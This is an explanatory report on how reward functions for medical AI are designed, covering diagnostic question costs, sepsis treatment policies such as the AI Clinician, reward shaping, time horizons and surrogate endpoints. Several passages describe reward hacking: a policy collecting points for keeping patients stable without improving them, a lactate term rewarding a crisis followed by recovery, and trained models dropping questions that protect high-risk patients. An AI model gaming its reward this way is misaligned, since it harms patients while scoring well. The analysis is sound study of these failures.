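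The best policy under this formula is a careful one, so the formula is not at fault. That policy is hard to learn because the model gets only a single number at the end of each conversation, which does not identify the question that helped. Dropping a question always saves 0.03, while asking it raises the score only if the model can already use the answer. Emergencies are also rare. Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, and losing 0.75 on both lowers the average score by 0.025, less than the 0.03 lost by asking every patient one more question.

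In the medication-renewal task, training the model to follow a safety protocol beforehand did not protect high-risk patients. After Murphy and Saenz trained it on example conversations that followed the protocol, the model asked 2.8 questions and scored 0.195 on high-risk patients. Training with the outcome reward then reduced the questions to 1.3 and the high-risk score to 0.032, below the untrained model's 0.151. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed this decline.

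### Paying for questions

An obvious remedy is to reward questions directly. Murphy and Saenz gave the model credit whenever an answer reduced its uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition, measured as entropy (H). Entropy is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With two equally likely conditions, entropy is 0.69. If an answer shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, entropy falls to 0.33, and the model's credit is the drop of 0.37 multiplied by a weight, λ.

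Over a whole conversation these credits add up to the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, so the training reward amounts to

$$R_{\text{train}} = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}})$$

The model gets the bonus for ending the conversation more certain, regardless of which questions it asked. Murphy and Saenz excluded the bonus from the test score, so the model could not raise that score just by becoming more certain.

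With λ at 0.2, the average score on chest and abdominal pain was 0.313, up from 0.285 with the outcome reward alone, although the ranges across three training runs overlap. The clearest gain was among the 35 moderate-risk patients, where the share with at least one of 12 attempts close to the best policy's score rose from 38% to 67%. But the model still asked only 2.1 questions on average, far fewer than the best policy.

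The evidence on emergencies is very thin, since the results with and without the extra credit differed by only one simulated patient in one run. By the same measure, the model handled one of the two high-risk patients in all three runs with the extra credit. With the outcome reward alone, it handled that patient in two runs and neither patient in the third.

The right weight also depends on the task. For anticoagulant dosing, where the best policy asks about 2.8 questions, Murphy and Saenz tried several weights:

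| Training | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | −0.022 |
| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

A useful question in this task reduces entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.03, the reward for that reduction is 0.01, a third of the penalty for asking, so the model has little incentive to ask. At λ = 0.2, the reward is about 0.07, which exceeds the penalty, so the model has an incentive to ask even if the answer can't change the dose. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding questions for their effect on the decision instead.

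At λ = 0.1 the model asked nearly the right number of questions but scored lower than it had before training. It may have asked the wrong ones or used the answers badly. The task also left little to gain, since even the best policy beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075. A weight of 0.2 caused over-questioning here but was too weak to prevent under-questioning in the other task. A general health care AI would face thousands of different decisions, and a single weight for all of them would probably make it ask too many questions in some and too few in others.

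Murphy and Saenz also encouraged more exploration by training the model to gather findings and choose an action in separate phases. At its best point in training, this version handled both high-risk patients, but it asked 4.4 questions on average. The share of low-risk patients for whom at least one attempt came close to the best policy fell from 48% to 4%, because the model kept asking questions when it should have stopped. With more training, the average rose to 5.0 questions and the advantage on emergencies disappeared. They also chose the best point using the test patients, so its results probably overstate how well the model performs.

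Training with rewards also failed to repair a gap left by the model's earlier training. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from a set of practice conversations. The resulting model had a good average score of 0.337 but scored −0.285 on high-risk patients. Training with credit for questions taught the model to avoid the worst outcomes and raised its high-risk score to 0.092. However, the share of high-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best policy fell from 100% to 14%.

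All these experiments used one small, 4-billion-parameter model. The patients were synthetic and always gave accurate yes-or-no answers, and no clinical expert had validated the values in U. Apart from the main comparison on chest and abdominal pain, each result comes from a single training run. Larger models may behave differently, but the small penalty for ignoring rare emergencies follows from arithmetic that does not depend on model size.

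### Copying the tests that clinicians ordered

Developers can avoid working out the value of each question by rewarding a system for ordering the tests that real clinicians ordered. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, did this for a system named DiagAgent. They first trained a language model on more than 114,000 hospital records to generate a plausible result for any test. DiagAgent then practised on these simulated patients with the reward

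$$R = r_{\text{diag}} + 0.5\,F_1 + r_{\text{turn}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise. F₁ measures how closely the system's list of tests matches a reference list from the patient's record. It is twice the number of tests that appear on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. The last term is 0.1 if the system finishes within 12 turns.

Qiu and colleagues also trained versions without the reward for tests. Adding the reward raised their 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.3% to 62.7% and its F₁ from 35.4% to 43.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.5%, while F₁ rose from 32.8% to 43.9%. The uncertainty ranges for accuracy overlap for both models. The gains in F₁ are larger, but they should be expected because the reward gives credit for the agreement that F₁ measures.

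The diagnosis reward alone also shortened the work-up, as in Murphy and Saenz's simulations. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 8.4 turns to 4.5, but its accuracy rose from 36% to 60%, so many of the turns it dropped were probably unnecessary. Average accuracy can't show whether patients with rare emergencies fared worse.

Rewarding a system for agreeing with the recorded work-up teaches it to reproduce that work-up, including the tests that made no difference. Suppose the record of the woman with three possible illnesses lists four tests, and the system has the right diagnosis after two of them. Its F₁ is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67, which adds 0.33 to its reward. Ordering the other two tests raises that amount to 0.50, although they change nothing for her. If the system then orders a fifth test that her doctors should have done but didn't, the amount falls to 0.44. The price of the tests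 doesn't affect the reward, and the last term is the same for two turns as for 12.

A system that learned from doctors would pick up their over-testing along with their good judgement. If those doctors scanned too freely for lung clots, the system would too. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model select the most informative tests from each record and leave out routine ones. But the model had the final diagnosis when it chose, so it may have dropped tests that were reasonable for ruling out other conditions.

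One of DiagAgent's failures shows that its reward left out urgent treatment. A patient with unstable circulation had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which a pregnancy outside the womb causes internal bleeding. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and an ultrasound and made the diagnosis quickly, but it did not start resuscitation or alert the surgeons, which physicians had marked as the most important steps. Qiu and colleagues point out that they designed it only for diagnosis, but a general system would be expected to handle those steps too.

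### Crediting a test by what happens next

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedAction* that the tests in a published case are a poor target, because a case report may include tests that were redundant or used only to manage treatment, and it leaves out many that would have been reasonable. They mainly train a model on example diagnostic conversations. In an extension added after peer review, they also train one with a reward that gives credit for a documented test only if the model's leading diagnosis does not then move further from the correct one. They measure this distance by counting the links between the two diagnoses in PrimeKG, a large network of medical concepts.

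| | Credit for the final answer | Credit for questions or tests | Pressure to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Saenz, outcome only | Depends on the action and the patient's condition | None | 0.03 per question |
| Murphy and Saenz, with question credit | Same | Weighted reduction in uncertainty | 0.03 per question |
| DiagAgent | 1 if correct | Up to 0.5 for matching the reference tests | 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns |
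| MedAction | 1 if correct | Up to 0.4 for documented tests that don't push the diagnosis away from the truth | Small penalty for repeated tests |

Only the rewards used by Murphy and Saenz distinguish dangerous mistakes from minor ones. The rewards for DiagAgent and MedAction don't include the price of a test or the harm it may do.

MedAction's reward cut the share of tests after which the diagnosis moved further from the truth to 4.6%, from 15.2% under a reward for plain overlap with the documented tests. That is a large change, but the measure is very close to what the reward encourages. A system that names pneumonia at the first turn and never reconsiders would keep its credit for every documented test, because its distance from the truth never grows. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the system changing its diagnosis less often. Hsu and colleagues considered giving credit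 only for tests that bring the diagnosis closer to the truth, but were concerned that the system would keep switching diagnoses to collect more credit.

The new reward also fails to separate choosing a test from interpreting its result. If the system orders the right scan but misreads the result, it loses the credit for ordering the scan. A sensible test still earns nothing if it is missing from the case report.

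Results from a 2026 model support the doubts about copying. Hsu and colleagues tested nine models on 300 cases of rare disease, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, with 82% of diagnoses correct. Only 42% of the tests it ordered matched the case reports, the lowest figure of the nine. It also ordered more of the documented tests than any other model, so it probably ordered many tests overall. Because the benchmark doesn't charge for tests, it can't show whether the extra ones were worthwhile.

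MedAction's simulated patients have another weakness. When the system asks for a test that is not in the case report, the reply is that the test is unavailable, which is the kind of clue that Nori and colleagues removed from their benchmark. Hsu and colleagues even instructed their first system to treat an unavailable test as a reason to consider other diagnoses. This may work well on published cases, where doctors usually did the tests that led to the answer. But in a hospital, a test may be unavailable because the scanner is broken, which doesn't make a clot any less likely.

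Another 2026 benchmark, Med-Inquire, also returns "not available" for such requests. He, Liu and colleagues (2026, *EvoClinician*) built it from 915 cases, assigned a cost to every question and test, and ran it with newer models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In their self-improving agent, a language model grades every action after each case by how much it reduced uncertainty and whether something cheaper would have done the same. Another model turns the grades into written rules for the next case. They report better diagnoses at lower cost than with other self-improving agents. One of their example rules requires the agent to state, before ordering a test, which decision the result would change. This is the idea behind the value of information, but the rule includes no utilities, so the agent still has to judge whether the change in the decision is worth the test.

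## Rewarding treatment that changes as the patient responds

A diagnostic agent can stop once it names a disease, but treatment goes on for hours or years, and every dose changes the patient's condition before the next. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a rule for choosing treatment at each point based on how the patient has responded so far. For example, a regime might be to give a patient half a litre of fluid, check her blood pressure in an hour, then choose between more fluid and a different drug.

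The treatment with the best immediate effect isn't always the best one to start with. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, give the example of an HIV doctor who foresees that the current drugs will lead to resistance and so may choose a different combination now. An objective for treatment therefore has to reward an action for the options it leaves open as well as for its immediate effect.

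### Working backwards from the next decision

The woman with low blood pressure had a 0.75 chance of being alive after 90 days if she got two litres of fluid at once, and 0.81 if she got half a litre and was then reassessed. The 0.81 depends on what her doctors do then. Suppose they can give more fluid or switch to a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The survival figures are again invented.

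| Blood pressure after half a litre | Chance of this | Alive after 90 days if fluid continues | Alive after 90 days with a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 52% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Still low | 48% | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Valuing the half litre starts with the later decision. The doctors should continue with fluid if her blood pressure is on target and switch if it is still low. With those choices, the half litre is worth 0.52 × 0.93 + 0.48 × 0.68 = 0.81.

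Suppose the ward is too busy to check on her, so she will get the same second treatment however she responds to the half litre. Continuing fluid then gives 0.72, and a vasopressor gives 0.74. If two litres at once still gives her 0.75, that becomes the better choice. The half litre is best only if someone will check her response and use it to choose the second treatment.

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the general form of this reasoning, the Bellman optimality equation:

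$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, E\left[\max_{a_{t+1}} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* if every later action is the best one available. The "max" is inside the average E because the system chooses its next action after seeing how the patient responded. If the "max" were outside the average, the formula would describe the busy ward, where one choice has to serve everybody.

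Parbhoo and colleagues planned treatment for HIV and sepsis in this way. Their program builds a tree from the patient's current condition, with a branch for each treatment and for each observation that might follow. At a fixed depth it stops and passes the values back up to the first decision.

### Survival as a teacher

The survival chances in the table are assumed. A system that learns from hospital records has to estimate them from who lived and who died. It therefore faces the *credit assignment* problem of working out which of many decisions was responsible for a result. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that a robust patient in intensive care may survive poor decisions, while a very sick one may die despite good ones. Learning from survival alone can therefore lead to what they call "superstitious learning".

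Averaging out this luck takes a lot of data. Suppose one dosing decision changes the death rate from 20% to 22%. A trial would need about 6,500 patients in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) used records of 15,415 adults with sepsis, but its system had to compare 25 combinations of doses, for patients in very different conditions, at every four-hour step of a stay. Doctors also don't assign doses at random.

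### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn which treatments to give from whether patients survived. The system, called the AI Clinician, recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis in intensive care.

The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states, each a group of similar measurements. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions. They estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected return. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Ignoring discounting, each percentage point added to the chance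 of survival raises the expected return by two points.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI's choices had a reliably higher average value than the doctors' choices. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. The mortality finding is weaker than it sounds, because doctors may find it easier to give the recommended dose to patients who are doing well.

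In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors by the same scoring method. They built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour stretch.

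They partly blamed the reward. Fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure within minutes or hours, but a system rewarded only for survival gets no direct feedback on that effect. They also blamed the scoring method, which gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors treated them very differently from how the AI would have.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) offers a further explanation based on their critique. The doses doctors usually give to very sick patients have consistently poor results, while rare doses can have high but unreliable estimates. Suppose ten rare doses were each tried on four patients, and every patient had a 60% chance of survival whatever the dose. There is about a 75% chance that at least one dose would have no deaths, and a system that picks the highest estimate would choose that dose.

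A month later came a reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that the no-drug score reflects only patients who really received no drugs, who were the healthiest. The AI Clinician used more vasopressor than the doctors did, so it was not just imitating the care of patients who needed nothing. They had also excluded rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, the AI's recommendation was something that doctors did more than 5% of the time. (In the other 237, nearly a third, it was something they did less often than that.)

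The researchers defended the survival reward by arguing that survival is what matters to patients. Trials have shown that treating to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, a known danger when drug trials use substitute measures of health. The researchers added that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. They also stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

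Komorowski and colleagues seem right about the goal, and Jeter and colleagues seem right about how hard it is to learn from that goal. The defence of the no-drug score is less reassuring. If the method can rank giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment because of which patients happened to go without them, then its ranking of the AI above the doctors is weak evidence that the AI's treatment is better.

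### Points for better laboratory values

Other researchers added *intermediate rewards*, which give the system credit at each step for signs that the patient is improving. Riachi and colleagues set out the formula from work that includes Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*:

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1} = \text{SOFA}_t > 0] + C_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) + C_2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1} - \text{lactate}_t)$$

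SOFA is an organ failure score that runs from 0 to 24, and lactate often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The weights C₀, C₁ and C₂ have to be negative for the reward to discourage deterioration. The first term then penalizes organ failure that doesn't change, the second penalizes organ failure that gets worse, and the third penalizes rising lactate. Before weighting, tanh limits the lactate term to between −1 and 1. At the end of the stay, the system gets +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

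The size of that final reward can determine whether an action gains or loses points overall. Suppose an action earns one point for a better laboratory value but raises the risk of death by two percentage points. If the final reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a death lowers the total by 200 points, so the extra risk subtracts 0.02 × 200 = 4 points on average and the action loses 3 overall. If the rewards are +15 and −15, the extra risk subtracts only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, and the action gains 0.4.

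The same action on the same patient switches from wrong to right at plus or minus 25. A designer who chooses 15 accepts up to 3.3 extra deaths per 100 patients in exchange for one laboratory point per patient, while one who chooses 100 accepts up to 0.5. Few designers would choose either rate if asked directly.

Even a large final reward may not outweigh the intermediate rewards, because the system can collect those many times. Stays in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps. If the final reward were plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, a policy that earned an extra point at each of 14 steps would score higher on average unless it raised the risk of death by more than seven percentage points. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, complain that designers often make the survival reward so large that the other rewards have little effect. They also find that designers mostly choose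 the weights without systematic justification.

Disturbingly, the policy that Raghu and colleagues trained with the organ-failure reward recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. They attributed this to the small number of such patients in the data. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation, from Omer Gottesman and co-workers. Very sick patients had received aggressive treatment and also had high organ-failure scores, so the data paired heavy treatment with low reward. The data had almost no very sick patients who went untreated, so the system could not learn that withholding treatment would be worse.

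To avoid choosing laboratory values by hand, Peng and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death from current measurements. They rewarded any fall in that risk, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. They chose this scale because the predicted risks covered a fairly small range, but it also changes how much each patient's improvement counts. Lowering a patient's risk from 2% to 1% earns a reward of 0.70, while lowering it from 50% to 40% earns only 0.41, although the second change saves ten times as many lives.

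Predicted risk can also mislead because the prediction comes from patients whom doctors went on to treat in their usual way, as Riachi and colleagues note. A condition that is safe under usual care may be dangerous under a new policy that treats the patient differently from then on.

Unlike these dosing systems, a general health care AI would also decide which tests to order, which creates another difficulty. Riachi and colleagues warn that a system penalized for bad results could learn to stop ordering the blood tests that would show an infection getting worse.

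### Intermediate rewards that keep the best policy

Intermediate rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, if they have a particular form. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked it out in 1999. The designer picks any function Φ, the *potential*, that says how promising each state is, and adds to the original reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

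This is *potential-based shaping*. It works because the additions cancel. Over two steps, the discounted total is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

and the middle state has dropped out. The same happens over any number of steps. If Φ is zero once care has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the patient's condition at the start. Every policy gets the same total, so the additions can't change which is best.

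Assume γ is 1 and the woman's potential starts at 50. If treatment raises it to 70, the system gains 20 points immediately and loses 70 when care ends. If treatment lowers it to 30, the system loses 20 points immediately and another 30 when care ends. Both cases total −50. The system therefore gets immediate feedback on whether she is improving, but only her survival can make the final scores of the two courses differ.

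Riachi and colleagues point out that neither the organ-failure reward nor the one based on predicted risk has this form. The lactate term shows why that matters. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 at each of the next four steps. Because tanh flattens large changes, the jump brings a penalty of 1.00 times the term's weight, while each fall brings a reward of 0.76 times the weight, or 3.05 times in total. The patient's lactate is back at 2 after a serious deterioration, but the system has gained a net reward of about twice the weight. If her lactate had stayed at 2, the system would have received no reward from this term.

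This can happen without the dosing system planning it, as long as the reward is higher for a crisis followed by a slow recovery than for no crisis at all.

Shaping leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged, so any faults in that reward remain. If the original reward gives +100 for any survivor, a patient who walks out of hospital and one who needs dialysis for life still count equally in determining the best policy. The guarantee that shaping won't change the best policy also doesn't extend to the policy a system actually learns from a few thousand records. A well-chosen potential makes learning easier, but choosing it takes medical knowledge.

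### Survival, step-by-step rewards, or both

Xu and colleagues compared these kinds of reward directly and added their own, medR, which a language model writes. The model picks the measurements that matter for a disease and clinicians check its choices. It then writes many candidate reward functions in computer code, all with the structure

$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

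Φ is higher when the patient's measurements are closer to normal. It gives less weight to old readings, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's condition now. Φ also shrinks as the stay gets longer. C is a penalty for more intensive treatment, and λ sets its weight. Xu and colleagues then use past records to choose among the candidates. They look for a reward that is higher for patients who survived with stable organ function, and that stays low when measurements are out of date or treatment is intensive.

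This reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it isn't added to a survival reward. Xu and colleagues deliberately removed the survival reward from training and do not claim that the best policy stays the same. When the rewards are added up over a stay, the health terms cancel except for the first and last. A policy therefore scores well if the patient's last measurements are good and the treatment was light. Death affects the total only through the readings that precede it. Because Φ shrinks over time, the difference between good and bad last readings also counts for less after a long stay than after a short one, which is strange for a medical objective.

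The tests covered three tasks: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857. A further reward, written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, provided a common score for comparing all the policies. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual care | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
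| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Step by step | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Mixed | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis and ventilation, the survival-only reward did clearly worse than the others, which is consistent with the credit assignment problem. For dialysis, the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the rewards. medR's lead over step-by-step rewards in sepsis is also within the uncertainty.

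The scores are estimates from old records of how well a policy meets a language model's criteria for good care, not survival rates. A metric that rewards steady measurements would favour policies trained to produce them, so the poor result for survival-only training may partly come from the choice of metric. The doctors' very low scores are another reason to doubt the metric, since doctors were presumably trying to keep their patients alive.

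Xu and colleagues also report a kind of reward hacking under mixed rewards. They say the policy can collect points for stability by keeping a patient safe but not improving, when it should be getting the patient ready to leave. They infer this from low efficiency scores and don't show an example patient. Still, any reward that gives points for each stable hour creates that incentive.

### How late is too late to count

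Every treatment objective has a *horizon*, the point after which outcomes no longer count. Komorowski and colleagues used survival at 90 days. Xu and colleagues prefer survival until discharge from intensive care, because a system should be judged only on what it can control. They worry that penalizing a system for a death 60 days after discharge could train it to treat stabilizing and discharging the patient as a mistake.

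That is a reasonable worry about learning, but a horizon that ends at discharge is a poor objective. Too much fluid might damage the woman's kidneys and contribute to her death two months later, yet the system that gave it to her would still receive the full reward. A designer could train on the shorter horizon, which is less noisy, and still judge the result on the longer one.

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) proposes maximizing the chance of surviving the intensive care stay, without the usual discount factor. If the risk of death is *h* at each step, the chance of survival is the product of all the (1 − *h*) terms, so risks of 5% and then 10% give 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A doctor can read this value as an 85.5% chance of survival, whereas a discounted sum of laboratory points has no such meaning. In the paper's sepsis data, the values from this method separated patients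 who lived from those who died much better than an ordinary survival reward did. The ordinary reward still gave high values to many patients in their last 24 hours of life.

Nanayakkara also notes that survivors fare very differently, and many return to hospital or die early. His objective does not capture these differences, and he excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving intensive care. Keeping the number easy to understand meant leaving out some of the late harm.

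With four-hour steps and γ = 0.99, discounting would shrink a penalty of 100 applied 90 days (540 steps) later to less than 0.5. The AI Clinician avoided this by placing the 90-day result at the last step of the patient's record. After 14 steps, the penalty still keeps about 87% of its value, so a late death carries nearly the same penalty as an early one. Two designers using the same γ and 90-day outcome could still get very different objectives, depending on the step at which they enter the result.

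The length of a time step also matters. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and a system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse but called it a first compromise between the data available and the speed of the illness.

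Nearly all later researchers kept the same time step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) was the first controlled comparison of different step lengths. It tested steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. Sun and Tang trained policies in two ways, which differed in how the system estimated what doctors would normally do. When the estimate was fixed, policies with steps of one or two hours were the most stable and did best overall. When the system learned the estimate during training, no step length was consistently better.

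The differences were small. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and only 5.9% of patients died, so the doctors scored about 94. With the fixed estimate and one-hour test data, the policies scored between 93.3 and 97.6, and each score was based on the equivalent of 50 patients or fewer. These results give reason to question the usual four-hour interval, but they are too weak to show which interval should replace it.

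Changing the length of the time step also changes how much future rewards are discounted over a given period, if the discount factor per step stays the same. Sun and Tang used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step during training, and their records covered up to 80 hours.

| Length of step | Steps in 80 hours | Weight of a reward at hour 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 0.45 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 0.67 |
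| 4 hours | 20 | 0.82 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 0.90 |

Survival at the end of a long stay was therefore worth half as much to the one-hour system as to the eight-hour one. Some of the differences between their policies may come from this and not from the finer view of the patient. To match 0.99 per four hours, a one-hour system would need a γ of about 0.9975. (Sun and Tang removed the discount when they evaluated the policies, so the scores themselves are comparable.)

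### Language models that revise a plan across visits

Xu and colleagues tested whether a language model could solve credit assignment, since it can read a patient's whole history. They gave a model each patient's full record, including whether the patient survived, and had it distribute 15 points of credit or blame among the steps it identified as decisive. They conclude that language models are not suited to this task, mainly because the resulting policies agreed less with doctors and varied more. However, their own scores were more favorable to the method, which scored −20.7 for ventilation, better than all three conventional rewards. A model given the outcome may also invent reasons for it, as people do.

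Google's work on AMIE instead has the language model plan the care itself. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) extended the system from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. A dialogue agent talks to the patient and keeps an updated summary, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. A management agent has up to a minute to plan what to do next.

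The management agent searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines and other reference documents and reads about six of them in full. It analyses the patient, sets goals for treatment, and writes a plan with a citation for each recommendation. It does this four times and merges the drafts. When the patient returns, the agent plans again using the history of earlier visits, including the patient's response to treatment. This is a dynamic treatment regime, though nobody defined a reward for each step or calculated backwards from later decisions. AMIE's designers did not specify whether it gives half a litre because the patient will be reassessed or because a guideline recommends it.

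The system's objective comes from several sources. Palepu and colleagues trained the dialogue agent with a reward model that had learned from people and language models choosing the better of two replies or two treatment recommendations. They used automated grading to choose the management agent's prompts, the amount of guideline text, and other settings. Much of the rest of the objective comes from the guidelines. None of these sources includes what happened to a patient after treatment.

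The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios from five specialties. Patient actors went through each scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, without being told which was which. Each run consisted of three text conversations about two days apart. Specialist physicians then rated the plans. AMIE's management reasoning was no worse than the doctors' overall, its treatments and tests were more precise, and its plans followed the guidelines more closely. On a separate multiple-choice test about medicines, AMIE did better than the doctors on the harder questions.

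Expert ratings avoid much of the credit assignment problem, because a specialist can recognize a good decision even when the patient would have died anyway. They also let a study use 100 cases instead of the many thousands it would need to measure survival. But an actor has no disease for a treatment to cure or make worse, so the study could show whether AMIE changed its plan sensibly in response to new information, though not whether the change would have helped.

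AMIE's advantage on guidelines is less impressive than its overall ratings. Palepu and colleagues based the scenarios on British guidelines and designed AMIE to use guideline text when writing its plans, so they measured something close to what they had built it to do. They also acknowledge that two doctors with the same patient and information may reasonably make different decisions. Scoring plans on agreement with guidelines can penalize a doctor who departs from one for a good reason.

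Guidelines also change, as the sepsis advice on a fixed volume of fluid did in 2026. Replacing a document in AMIE's library could make that correction without retraining, which is an advantage over a reward built into a trained model. Whoever maintains the library therefore controls part of the objective.

The Boston study of AMIE involved real patients, but there was only one visit to plan for with each patient. The researchers could not check whether the treatments AMIE proposed worked, because nobody had received them.

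## When a measurable stand-in for health is optimized

Even when patients receive the treatment an AI system proposes, their records seldom show how much it helped them. Hospitals keep records to treat and bill patients, so the file of the woman with three possible illnesses will contain her blood pressure, her lactate and the price of her scan, but probably not whether she can climb her stairs three months later. If she feels well enough to stay at home, the file will have no new entries. Her record also can't show the treatment's benefit directly, because that is the difference between her health with the treatment and without it, and only one of the two can be observed.

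Designers therefore use something that the record does contain. In drug trials, a measure that replaces an outcome patients would notice themselves, such as a heart attack or death, is a *surrogate endpoint*. Every common stand-in can improve without the patient getting any better:

| Stand-in | Its attraction | How to improve it without helping the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | Fast, numerical and easy to repeat | Transfuse blood to correct a low count and leave the bleeding ulcer untreated |
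| Spending | Billing systems capture nearly every service | Order fewer tests and treatments, including those the patient needs |
| Length of stay | Admission and discharge dates are exact | Send patients home too early or transfer them elsewhere |
| Adherence (taking medicines as prescribed) | Pharmacies log each refill | Refill automatically whether or not she takes the pills, and never stop a drug she no longer needs |
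| Patient satisfaction | A short questionnaire is cheap | Prescribe antibiotics for a cold and avoid mentioning her smoking |

Satisfaction matters especially for language models, because developers already train them on which answers people prefer. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed survey data on 51,946 American adults. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied, after adjustment for age, illness and other differences. This shows that satisfaction is a poor guide to survival, but not that pleasing patients harms them, because very sick people may grow fonder of their doctors.

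*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three kinds of faulty proxy. A *misweighted* proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, and is the only kind that better weights would fix. An *ontological* error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as spending for illness. A proxy with the wrong *scope* covers too small an area or too short a time, as when survival is tracked only until hospital discharge.

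### Two trials that improved the number

Doctors faced this problem long before anyone trained an AI on patient records. In the 1980s, they knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

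The trial's design favoured the drugs, because patients tried them first and the investigators randomized only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported on 1,498 of these patients in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

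Extra beats are partly a sign of a scarred heart, and suppressing them doesn't heal the scar. The drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart muscle. Where muscle is damaged or short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back on itself and start a fatal rhythm, which is the usual explanation for the deaths. The drugs therefore reduced the extra beats that doctors were counting but added a risk of death that the count didn't measure. An AI system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have given the drugs to all of these patients.

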